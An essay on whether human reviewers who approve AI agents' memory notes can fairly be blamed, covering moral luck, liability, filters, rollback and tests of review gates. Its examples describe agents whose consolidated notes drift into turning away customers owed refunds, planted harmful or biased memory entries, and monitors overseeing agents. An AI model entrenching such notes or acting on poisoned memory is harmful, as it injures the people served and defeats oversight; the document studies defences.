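Whether the blame is unfair depends on what makes a person morally responsible. Philosophers usually name two conditions, control and knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). On one standard account, described in the same encyclopedia's *Moral Responsibility*, having control means being able to do otherwise. The knowledge condition concerns what the person was aware of. Suppose John presses a button that he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. It seems wrong to blame John, although he pressed the button freely.

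To be blameworthy, John would plausibly have to be aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong, its possible consequences, and at least one alternative. Some philosophers think he must have foreseen a broken arm, while others think it is enough that he foresaw someone getting hurt. Many require only that he could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

Gaube and colleagues, who study oversight of AI, similarly write that overseers can intervene only if they understand when to act and have enough control to do so. They warn that poor design can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it.

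The clinic's receptionist had control over the March note, since rejecting it would have kept it out of the store. But they thought they were approving a sentence about phone calls, not changing which prescriptions a doctor would see, and nothing about the note looked wrong. Anyone who works at a clinic knows that a missed call can hurt a patient, but almost any note about patients carries that kind of vague risk. If that were enough for blame, reviewers could avoid blame only by rejecting nearly everything. The receptionist therefore deserves little blame, if any. They would deserve more if the note had been an instruction to renew heart medicines without asking a doctor, because the danger would have been clear from the wording.

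With a series of notes, such as the appliance shop's six about refunds, a reviewer can control each note without controlling the harm. The reviewer also has more difficulty knowing about the danger, because it is in the pattern. Baum and colleagues describe an imaginary AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal has a good reason, such as a full diary, but over a week most go to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The head would object to that pattern but can't see it in any one refusal.

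Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, simulated the records of an AI agent that manages loans and guesses borrowers' sex from their names. Among borrowers with similar risk, the agent proposed penalties about 6 percentage points more often for those it took to be women. This bias was planted to test an auditing method, which found it by comparing 6,000 accounts. A person approving the agent's proposals one at a time, at 300 a day, would have had almost no chance of noticing it.

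A reviewer who had the means and time to look up the earlier notes may be at fault for not doing so. But Hossain and colleagues argue that the interface, not the reviewer, should assemble the relevant history. If they are right, most of the fault at the shop lies with whoever designed a screen that showed one note at a time.

The reviewer of a rewritten memory store knows that they haven't read most of it, so accepting 500 notes after ten minutes is a conscious risk. How much blame they deserve depends largely on who decided on ten minutes. An employee who chose to stop reading is at fault, but one whose manager allowed no more time is much less to blame. The reviewer also has limited control, because rejecting the store discards every useful change in it, and correcting single entries fixes only the errors they have found.

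Even a reviewer with plenty of time and information may not have made the decision that mattered. In *The Decision No One Authored*, Walton (2026) describes a recruiter who picks candidates from an AI-ranked list. The recruiter can override the ranking, and the firm can say who signed off, but the recruiter never examined the definition of a "high performer" on which the ranking depends. Walton thinks that blaming a person in this position is closer to scapegoating than to holding them responsible. Similarly, the shop's reviewer checked whether the notes were true, but nobody asked them whether high ratings and quickly closed cases were the right signs of a well-settled complaint.

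### Reviewers who should have known

Defenders of approval can rightly reply that some reviewers deserve the blame. Ignorance is no excuse when it is the person's own fault. If John had walked past a sign saying that the button starts the treadmill, most philosophers would still blame him for Mary's injury. A reviewer who skips a clear warning, or approves an obviously dangerous note, is at fault in the same way. Critics of approval gates have to accept this, but it doesn't weaken their argument much, because it applies only to notes whose danger a reviewer could see.

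Approval fatigue is a harder case. Michael Zimmerman and some other philosophers hold that people are to blame for their ignorance only if it results from something they did knowing it was wrong. On that view, a reviewer who decides to stop reading the notes is blameworthy, but one who slips into clicking "approve" without noticing is not. Other philosophers find this far too lenient. They give the example of a babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food. The babysitter still seems to be at fault.

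The people who blame the babysitter seem to be right, so a tired reviewer can be at fault too. But a babysitter has one child to look after, whereas a reviewer may have approved hundreds of harmless notes before the bad one. Walton points out that a good track record makes it reasonable to trust a system, and that people then stop feeling the need to check it, even when checking still matters. Whoever designs a job in which almost every answer is "approve" can expect reviewers' attention to lapse, and should share the blame when it does.

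### Two careful reviewers and one injured patient

Suppose receptionists at two clinics read the same March note with the same care, and both approve it. At the first clinic, the agent lets through a renewal that a doctor should have seen, the medicine injures a patient, and the receptionist is investigated. At the second, the agent makes the same mistake, but the patient happens to mention the medicine to the doctor in time, and the receptionist isn't investigated.

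Philosophers call this moral luck. According to *Moral Luck* (Nelkin, 2025), it occurs when we can correctly judge someone morally even though much of what we judge them for was beyond their control. Bernard Williams, who introduced the phrase, expected it to sound like a contradiction, because many people think luck can't make anyone morally better or worse.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Zimmerman holds that even foreseen consequences add nothing to the blame a person deserves for deciding to do wrong. If so, the two receptionists deserve the same blame, which is probably none. Most people react less consistently, condemning a drunk driver who kills someone more than one who gets home safely, although both took the same risk.

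An approval log makes this kind of luck matter more, because it lets investigators trace bad outcomes to individuals. Suppose receptionists at 100 clinics approve the same note, and at each clinic it has an independent 1% chance of injuring a patient. Each receptionist then has a 1% chance of facing an investigation. For the developer that supplies all 100 clinics, the chance of at least one injury is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The developer can insure against that risk or improve the product, but a receptionist can do little about it.

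Compensation has to depend on outcomes, since only an injured patient needs it, but an employer can base discipline on what the reviewer knew at the time. Both receptionists would then be treated alike.

Baum and colleagues think that accepting some luck is part of taking on any role. In their account, whether an agent's rules cover the cases that come up is a matter of luck for the person who sets them. Their view seems fair for someone who chose to use the agent and decided what it may do, but it is less convincing for a receptionist whose manager added memory approval to an already full day.

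### What else a reviewer might be there to do

The discussion so far has covered only one job for the reviewer, which is catching bad notes. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine jobs that lawmakers may want a person to do in an automated system, often several at once. The paper is about algorithms in general, but all nine could apply to agent memory.

| Job | What it could mean for agent memory | Does it depend on catching bad notes? |
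|---|---|---|
| Correction | Rejecting or editing notes that are false, biased or wrong for a particular person | Yes |
| Resilience | Stopping the agent from saving notes when it malfunctions | Partly, since the reviewer has to notice the malfunction |
| Justification | Giving people reasons for what the agent remembers | No, but the reviewer has to know the reasons |
| Dignity | Making sure that a person has considered what the agent keeps about someone | No, but the reviewer has to read the notes |
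| Accountability | Answering or paying for harm | No |
| Standing in | Showing regulators or customers that the company has done something | No |
| Friction | Slowing the growth of the store | No |
| "Warm body" | Keeping a person employed | No |
| Interface | Helping users to deal with the agent's memory | No |

A low catch rate therefore doesn't make a reviewer useless. But some of these jobs don't require the reviewer to read anything. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people in automated systems are only stand-ins. They also use Elish and Tim Hwang's term "liability sponge" for a person who absorbs liability without real power over the outcome. Such a person is also a moral crumple zone if this protects someone else, such as the company that designed the system.

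A strong argument for approval is that it respects the dignity of users who review their own agent's memory. It gives them a say in what the agent keeps about them, which has value even if they never catch a dangerous note. This justifies offering users the approval step, but not treating each approval as consent to whatever the agent does later. The argument is weaker for employees, because when the clinic's receptionist approves a note about a patient, the patient has no more say than before.

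Reviewers also correct plain errors, such as a wrong returns deadline. Crootof and colleagues cite MIDAS, a system Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect benefit fraud. It charged people with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Among cases that a person had reviewed, 44% were wrong. The reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that review helped. Officials still approved many false accusations. Mandatory approval of agent memory could likewise prevent some harm and still move the blame for the rest onto reviewers.

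### Would approval make developers more careful?

Approval might also deter careless design. A developer who knows that people will read every note has a reason to make the notes clear, and a deployer that pays for review has a reason to want fewer of them. But approval can weaken the incentive if it lowers what the developer expects to pay for injuries. Suppose each party pays only its own share of the damages. The negligence formula B < P × L compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. For a developer that cares only about money, the precaution is worth buying if

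B < s × P × L

where s is the share of the damages that the developer would pay.

Suppose a safer consolidation process would cost $800 a year for each customer and prevent an average of $1,000 in injuries. A developer that had to pay for every injury would save $200 by adopting it. If juries assigned 30% of the fault to reviewers, the developer would expect to save only $700 in damages, which is less than the process would cost.

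If the reviewer is the shop's employee, the shop pays the other 30% and has a reason to demand a better product. A freelancer or the agent's own user would have to pay that share themselves, and probably can't get the product changed. Approval is therefore most likely to weaken the incentive for good design when the reviewer has the least bargaining power.

### Does someone have to answer for each note?

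Another reply is that approval leaves somebody answerable. Without a named person, an injured patient might be told only that the AI had decided. Baum and colleagues agree that someone should always have to answer for what an agent does, but they separate this from blame. People who are answerable owe an explanation to those the agent has harmed. They are open to blame only if they can neither show that nothing went wrong nor give a good excuse.

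In this account, the person who delegates work to an agent is answerable for harm even if they did everything right. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can't be answerable for a harm they had no opportunity to avoid. Baum and colleagues reply that the person could have taken precautions against that kind of harm earlier, when deciding what the agent may do and how to check on it.

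At the shop, the managers who set up the agent and its memory had that opportunity, but the reviewer did not. Someone at the shop is therefore answerable even without a reviewer, and naming one may send the customer's questions to a person who can't answer them. This stretches the theory a little, because Baum and colleagues wrote it for one person in charge of an agent and say that the case of organisations needs further work.

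They also reject the idea that responsibility is like a pie, in which a bigger slice for one person leaves less for the others. The developer and the person who delegated the work can each be fully answerable for the same harm. If that is right, a reviewer's signature need not reduce anyone else's responsibility. But damages are a fixed sum, and when juries divide fault by percentage, a larger share for one party leaves less for the others. The claim that approval moves blame is therefore more plausible for financial liability than for moral responsibility.

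Darapaneni and colleagues similarly hold that the lender whose reviewer approved 300 proposals a day remains accountable for the accounts its agent wrongly froze, and that the reviewer's approvals are evidence that the oversight failed. They write that a company that relies on such a reviewer has designed "for blame rather than for control". They acknowledge that no court has yet divided responsibility between a company that uses an agent and the person who reviews its proposals.

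### Moving blame without meaning to

Mandatory approval can move blame to reviewers without anyone intending it. The companies that built memory gates gave other reasons for them. Nous Research also leaves its gate off by default, and LangChain advises against approval for scheduled agents, which a company that mainly wanted someone to blame would be unlikely to do. Deployers, who decide which employee's name goes into the log, have said much less about why they require approval.

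Mandatory approval can shift blame to the reviewer even when the policy is meant only to protect the public. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for a person to oversee algorithms in government. Most research suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. Green argues that the policies also legitimise flawed systems. A government agency may use an algorithm because an official will check its results, without examining whether the algorithm is good enough or whether the official can really check it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can hold the official accountable.

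Mandatory approval can increase the total harm by legitimising a bad system, which is a more serious charge than that it moves blame. The clinic's managers might never have let an agent store notes about prescriptions without someone to approve them. If the receptionist could catch few of the dangerous notes, the approval step made a risky use of the agent look acceptable.

Green wrote about decisions such as whether a judge should release a defendant before trial, where an official checks one prediction about one person. Memory notes differ from these predictions, and many carry much lower stakes. But reliance on human oversight persists, and according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), such oversight is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government use of AI.

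The people who develop and deploy a system may face few consequences when it contributes to an accident. In August 2017, the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. Crootof and colleagues report that the captain had switched the ship's new navigation system to manual mode because it had been prone to errors. He didn't know that this removed several safeguards and let sailors transfer the steering between stations by accident. The display showing which station was steering was too small for either helmsman to notice the mix-up. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide. It then committed almost half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers. Nobody who had developed or deployed the system faced any known consequences.

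Some legal scholars want to reverse this pattern. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a 2024 law article, proposes moving liability from the people inside automated systems to those outside them.

### How to tell what a gate is for

The argument that mandatory approval mainly moves blame is strongest when an employee or contractor must approve isolated notes from a long queue, or a whole rewritten memory store in a few minutes. It is weakest when users decide what their own agents keep. Most cases probably fall in between, and a few observable facts would help show where.

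One test of whether mandatory approval mainly moves blame is what happens to reviewers who reject an agent's memory notes. *LAAF* (2026), which distinguishes real review from ceremonial sign-off, points out that oversight depends partly on whether an institution will accept the consequences of an override. An investigator could check whether managers often reverse rejections, or whether reviewers who reject many notes get worse ratings or fewer hours. If either is true, reviewers have the authority to reject notes but can't use it without risking being overruled or penalized.

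Hindi (2025), in *Green*, reports that Green has since remarked that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. A reviewer with 300 proposals in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, without breaks or other work. That might be enough for a simple note, but not for one that requires reading a long conversation.

The reviewer's power needs testing in practice, because a job description may overstate it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends choosing a real action and checking whether the supposedly accountable person can reject it, change its scope, stop it, see the evidence and reverse the result. For memory, a tester could pick a note from last month and ask the reviewer to explain why it was approved, then to remove it and everything that consolidation has built on it. If the reviewer can't do this, the guidance is to give them the missing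 powers or make someone else responsible. Crootof and colleagues set a similar standard, under which a person may legitimately be responsible if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision.

The best test of whether mandatory approval mainly moves blame is whether the company would keep it without the legal protection. The company could find out by promising in writing never to use an approval against a reviewer and to pay any damages a reviewer owed. If it still wanted the approval step, it would presumably value the notes that reviewers reject or the say that users gain. If it lost interest, legal protection was probably a large part of the appeal. Cost could also explain the change, so it would help to know first how many planted bad notes the reviewers catch. If they catch most of them, the approval step is worth keeping whatever the company's motives.

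## What would make a reviewer's responsibility fair?

Reviewers should answer only for what they could know and change when they made the decision. The clinic's receptionist could judge the March note, but not how the agent would later interpret it. An organisation can make reviewers' responsibility fair by giving them more information and control, by accepting responsibility for whatever they still can't see or change, or both.

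### Sending people fewer notes

If software stored the safe notes and discarded the useless ones, reviewers would have more time for the rest. *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) describes such a filter, GovMem, for agents that learn from one another's work. It addresses the problem that repetition can look like evidence. Five agents may report the same thing because each discovered it separately, or because they all read the same outdated page.

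GovMem collects similar observations into one proposed note. It groups observations that share a prompt, a tool or an earlier event, so that copies don't count as separate support. It then looks for evidence against the note and checks whether the note is broader than the evidence justifies. It stores the note, rejects it or sends it to a person.

Qi and colleagues compared several filters on 120 proposed notes from their own project. People had labelled each note as safe to store, unsafe or in need of review.

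| Filter | Share of stored notes that were mistakes | Share of good notes stored without review | Share of all notes sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count separate sources and check scope | 37.1% | 98.5% | 4.2% |
| GovMem | 3.2% | 44.8% | 69.2% |
| Send every note without independent evidence to a person | 3.3% | 88.1% | 49.2% |
| Let the model GPT-5.5 decide | 9.7% | 97.0% | 37.5% |

GovMem made one mistake in the 31 notes it stored, but it left more than two-thirds of the notes to a person. The simpler rule in the third row was almost as safe and sent people fewer notes. For the company with 10,000 memory writes a year, at 33 seconds each, GovMem would reduce the reviewer's work from about 92 hours to 63, and the simpler rule to 45. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the notes left for the reviewer would be the difficult ones.

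GovMem did worse on notes from outside coding agents. Two people judged 133 of these and, after settling their disagreements, found none safe to store automatically. They rejected all 11 that had passed an automatic check for verified evidence, often because the evidence was only routine output from a testing program. Qi and colleagues had deliberately picked suspicious and borderline notes, so the result doesn't mean agents never write good ones.

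The two judges initially agreed on only 58.6% of the notes. They mostly disagreed about whether to reject a note or look into it further, and they never both wanted to store the same note. A reviewer whose screen offers only "approve" and "reject" can't hold a note until someone has checked it, as careful judges often wanted to do.

GovMem sorts notes by the strength of their evidence, not their importance. The refund notes were true, and several had good evidence. A deployer would also need a list of subjects that a person always reviews, such as money, health and when the agent should ask for help. Whoever writes that list should be responsible for what it leaves out.

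A system can also keep a filter's assessment of a note after the note enters the store. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model scores each lesson an agent learns, for instance on whether it is likely to hold in other situations. Doubtful lessons can stay provisional, which keeps them out of ordinary use, and the scores later affect how the system retrieves, merges and archives notes. On software and web tasks, agents succeeded more often when the system kept the scores than when it checked lessons only once, at the start. The tests did not measure harm, but the same method could preserve a reviewer's doubts. If the receptionist had marked the March note "one doctor only", that warning could have survived consolidation.

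It is hard to predict how much work a filter will leave for people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A deployer should therefore measure the workload in a trial before deciding how many reviewers it needs.

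### When old approvals decide new notes

According to Munirathinam, Memorywire has an optional feature that tracks which patterns a reviewer always approves or rejects, and after a set number of consistent decisions it allows matching notes automatically. The log records each automatic decision. flux7's *Auto-approve from mem7* describes a similar rule for agents' proposed actions, with a default threshold of three approvals and no rejections.

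Three approvals are weak evidence that a type of note is safe. If one in five notes of that type is harmful and the reviewer catches every harmful one, there is still about a 51% chance (0.8³) that the first three are harmless and the rule takes over. A reviewer who caught only 13.6% of harmful notes, the rate for Anthropic's testers with commands, would approve three harmful notes in a row about 64% of the time (0.864³).

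flux7's software also adds its automatic approvals to the record of past decisions that it consults. This resembles the problem with the refund notes, where the agent took the effects of its earlier notes as new evidence. A safer rule would count only human decisions and regularly send a sample of the automatic ones back to a person.

The reviewer should answer for the three notes they read. Whoever turned the rule on and set the threshold should answer for later approvals, because that person chose to apply old decisions to notes nobody had read. In a company, this will usually be a manager or administrator. For each automatic approval, the log should name that person and the rule, not the reviewer. Users who turn on such a rule for their own agent are responsible for that choice, provided the screen explained what the rule would cover.

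People often grant permissions that are broader than they need. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026 almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules allowed practically any command. Anthropic's auto mode ignores the broadest rules. A deployer could similarly exclude money, health and other sensitive subjects from automatic approval.

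### Showing what a note will do

Provenance helps a reviewer check whether a note is true. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes notes that cite the lines of code supporting them. The agent checks those lines before it uses a note. When GitHub planted false notes with bad citations, the agents found the contradictions and corrected the notes in every test case. This check leaves a reviewer less exposed to blame for a note that was true when reviewed but later became false.

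Code is an easy case because the agent can reread the file that contains the evidence. The refund notes would have passed the same check, since each one matched its source. After consolidation, a reviewer also needs to see where each part of a sentence came from. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* proposes giving every memory a record that traces it back to its original sources through each summary and merger. The record can keep these links even after someone deletes the source text, which reduces the conflict with privacy.

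Reviewers also need to know whom a note will affect. In May, GitHub (2026) changed Copilot's approval prompt to show whether a note will apply only to the user or to all the project's contributors. With just that extra line of text, a reviewer could reasonably decide to spend longer on a note that affects a hundred colleagues.

Showing a reviewer the notes on the same subject, with a link to the rest, would be more useful than showing the whole store. The relevant history helped Hossain's volunteers, but it also slowed their decisions and led to more mistaken rejections.

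The reviewer could learn most from a trial run. Before asking for approval, the software would have the agent answer 20 old requests, once with the proposed note and once without it, and show the reviewer which answers changed. Al-Tawaha's team used a similar comparison to study agents, but nobody appears to have tested it as an aid for reviewers. Each trial would take 40 runs, so a deployer might reserve it for important notes. It would also usually miss rare effects. If a note matters to one request in 100, there is only about an 18% chance that the 20 old requests include one it affects.

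### Undoing an approval

An approval is less risky for the reviewer if people can easily reverse it. Expiry dates reverse approvals automatically. GitHub deletes Copilot's notes after 28 days without use, but the 28 days may start again whenever Copilot checks a note and uses it. Expiry removes unused notes, but it wouldn't remove an entrenched goal, because the agent keeps using the notes that support it.

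With a fixed 90-day limit, the clinic's March note would have lapsed in June unless someone had renewed it. But someone with 500 notes to review every 90 days would have to make about 2,000 decisions a year, or eight each working day. They would probably renew most of the notes without much thought, so fixed limits make more sense for the few notes that could hurt someone.

Periodic review can catch patterns that checking notes one at a time misses. Someone could read all the notes on refunds together once a month, preferably someone who didn't approve them and has no reason to defend them. This takes time, and a month may be too long to wait if the agent handles medicines.

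Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* offers rollback, which restores the store to an earlier state. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, reports that researchers have studied recovery less than storage and retrieval, and calls rollback "the rarest capability" in a heading.

Restoring an old version also discards every good note added since. Removing only the bad notes avoids this but may leave behind notes the agent derived from them. The memory security survey cites a study in which removing harmful skills restored little of an agent's lost performance. Removing everything derived from them restored more, but not all of it.

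How many memories a deletion erases depends on how much conversation each summary covers. In another experiment that the survey cites, deleting 1% of conversation turns erased 73% of the derived memories when the system had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it had summarised four turns at a time. Developers can therefore make approvals easier to undo by having the system summarise fewer turns at a time. Agents also struggle to remove notes selectively. In *MemSecBench* (2026), about 30% of attempted repairs removed the harmful content but also lost harmless memories that the agent needed.

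Munirathinam tested several ways to clean a store after someone had planted harmful notes in it. The score was

recovery = H(share of harmful content removed, share of useful notes kept) × resistance to the harm coming back

where H is the harmonic mean, an average that is low if either number is low. Doing nothing scores zero, and so does deleting everything. Removing notes by source scored 0.64, the best of seven methods, while software that looked for suspicious wording scored only 0.036. Munirathinam also created the benchmark, so other researchers should repeat the test.

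Removal by source did not work when harmful content was mixed into a legitimate note from a trusted source. Deleting the note would also have lost its useful part, so memorywire's recovery tool sets such notes aside for a person to judge. The refund notes pose a similar problem, because they all came from trusted sources and most were useful. Someone who understood the shop would have to decide which to keep. Even a perfect rollback would not refund the customers who had already missed the deadline.

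### Testing the gate

To tell whether a gate works, a deployer needs to know its catch rate. It can measure this by adding harmful-looking test notes to the queue, with software that keeps them out of the store even if the reviewer approves them. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose a similar test for people who oversee AI agents at AI companies. In the two American precedents they cite, airport security officers sometimes see fake weapons inserted into X-ray images of real bags, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results are known but hidden from the staff.

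Test items may also make people more alert. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which students searched for letters that seldom appeared. In the last experiment, students found 68.7% of these letters without test displays and 74.4% when the researchers mixed 50 test displays into 150 real ones. False alarms stayed below 2%. The improvement came mainly from making the letters seem less rare, although students who received feedback did better overall.

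In another of these experiments, students looked for two letters, but all the test displays contained the same one. They got no better at finding the other. If the same holds for memory notes, testing reviewers only with plainly dangerous notes might not help them notice something like the refund pattern. Some tests should therefore be sets of harmless-looking notes that add up to a bad rule. Reading a note is quite different from looking for a letter, though, so the size of the benefit may differ.

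Testing would take little of the reviewer's time. Suppose the company with 10,000 writes a year adds 50 test notes, about one a week. At 33 seconds each, they would take less than half an hour in total. If the reviewer rejects 30 of them, the estimated catch rate is 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. But the tests would raise the share of harmful-looking notes only from 0.1% to 0.6%, far below the share in Becker's experiments, so they would do little to improve the reviewer's vigilance.

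Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate real performance, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Deployers should therefore report other figures too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing the typical review time with the time available, and comparing how often people overrule the machine with how often it is wrong. Someone who never overrules a machine that is known to make mistakes isn't really reviewing it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests recording whether people found each defect during review or only afterwards. For memory, that would show how many bad notes passed review.

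Publishing these figures would let outsiders judge whether an approval means much. Airport screening is a poor model here because, as Becker and colleagues note, the American performance data are classified. Deployers could publish results for each gate without naming reviewers or revealing the test notes. They should also treat a low score as a fault in the gate first. If managers used the tests mainly to find employees to discipline, the tests would just be another way to blame reviewers.

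### What an approval should certify

If a reviewer only clicks "approve", people may later disagree about what the reviewer was vouching for. The deployer could settle this in advance by having the reviewer approve a specific statement, such as "I read this note and the evidence shown with it, and they agree. I have not checked how the agent will use the note or any later version of it." A reviewer who had also seen a trial run could certify a little more. A statement that the note is "safe" would be worse than no statement, because hardly any reviewer could know that.

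Such a statement wouldn't bind an injured customer, a court or a licensing body, though it would be evidence of what the reviewer had agreed to do. So the deployer should also promise to pay the reviewer's legal costs and any damages. Employees in California and Germany already have some such protection, but contractors may have none.

A deployer's promise to indemnify reviewers would be almost worthless if it excluded negligence, because an injured customer suing a reviewer would normally have to prove negligence. A fairer promise would exclude only reviewers who meant to cause harm or knew that a note was dangerous. The deployer would also need insurance, because it might be unable to pay if it went bankrupt. When it buys the agent, it could ask the developer to agree not to seek money from individual reviewers.

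Protected reviewers might become careless, but the deployer can still retrain or reassign anyone who repeatedly fails fair tests. Threatening reviewers with ruin is a poor way to make them more attentive. Nobody appears to have tested how indemnities affect memory reviewers.

Reviewers who reject notes need protection as well. The deployer shouldn't set a target for approvals or hold reasonable rejections against a reviewer, and a manager who overrules a rejection should have to sign for the note personally. Some useful notes will be lost or delayed as a result.

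One named executive should be responsible for the gate itself, with the budget and authority to hire reviewers, shorten the queue and turn the agent's memory off. Without that budget and authority, the executive would be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that neither the reviewer nor the accountable owner belong to the team that builds or operates the models.

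### The refund notes under these rules

With the measures above, the appliance shop could divide the work like this:

| Step | Who sees what | Who can stop it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January notes on setup help and delivery times | Software checks them against the shop's own records. | The person who reads all the refund notes each month | The executive responsible for the gate, who approved the filter |
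| 9 February note on customer ratings | The reviewer sees the January notes and a trial run in which the agent offers replacements first. | The reviewer, who adds "always mention both options" | The reviewer for checking what was on the screen, and the executive for what the screen left out |
| 9 March note on customers who stopped asking | The reviewer sees the full conversations, including those of customers who gave up. | The reviewer, who holds the note | The same as in February |
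| 31 March rule made from the notes | The head of customer service sees the rule, its sources and a trial run. | The head of customer service | The head of customer service |
| Complaints in April | Support staff see how many customers asked for a refund in time and how many got one. | Any of them can suspend the rule. | The shop, to its customers |

The developer would be responsible for faults in its software, such as a screen that left out a source. The reviewer would still have duties, and it would be fair to blame them if they ignored a trial run in which the agent turned away customers who were entitled to refunds.

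Even with these measures, the customer might not get the refund, because the head of customer service might like the fall in refunds and approve the rule. But then the agent would be following a policy a manager had chosen, and the shop couldn't reasonably blame the support employee who had checked the notes.

### The case for removing the human gate

A deployer could avoid most of this work by letting software decide which notes to store and taking responsibility for the results. No employee's name would appear beside a harmful note. The deployer would also have a strong reason to choose a good system, because it couldn't blame a reviewer for a bad one's mistakes.

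Anthropic's classifier supports this case, since it caught 89% of dangerous commands when people caught far fewer. Classifiers can also improve quickly. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested Anthropic's with invented attacks, and Anthropic reports that the share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after changes. But these tests involved commands and other immediate actions. The best evidence on memory is less encouraging, because Qi's judges found no outside note that was safe to store automatically. Software could discard every doubtful note, which might be fine for an agent that formats meeting notes, but a medical agent that forgot an allergy could kill someone.

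*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more broadly that people need to supervise agents while they work, because neither testing beforehand nor checking outputs afterwards can reliably catch agents' errors. This doesn't clearly support having a reviewer approve every note, since the reviewer decides before the agent has used it. Counting how many customers get their refunds is closer to that kind of supervision.

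Human review can shrink a great deal once software does most of the checking. Pistillo and colleagues report that automatic monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week and that people review about 50 of them. They also found no published test of how well human reviewers perform behind such monitors. A deployer that removed its gate would still need people to check a random sample of stored notes, because without any human checks it might not notice that its classifier had begun to miss a new type of harmful note.

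Removing the gate makes most sense where an employee or contractor faces a long queue of routine notes that could do little harm. Users should still be able to review what their own agents remember. Rules that affect customers or patients should go to someone with the authority to set them.
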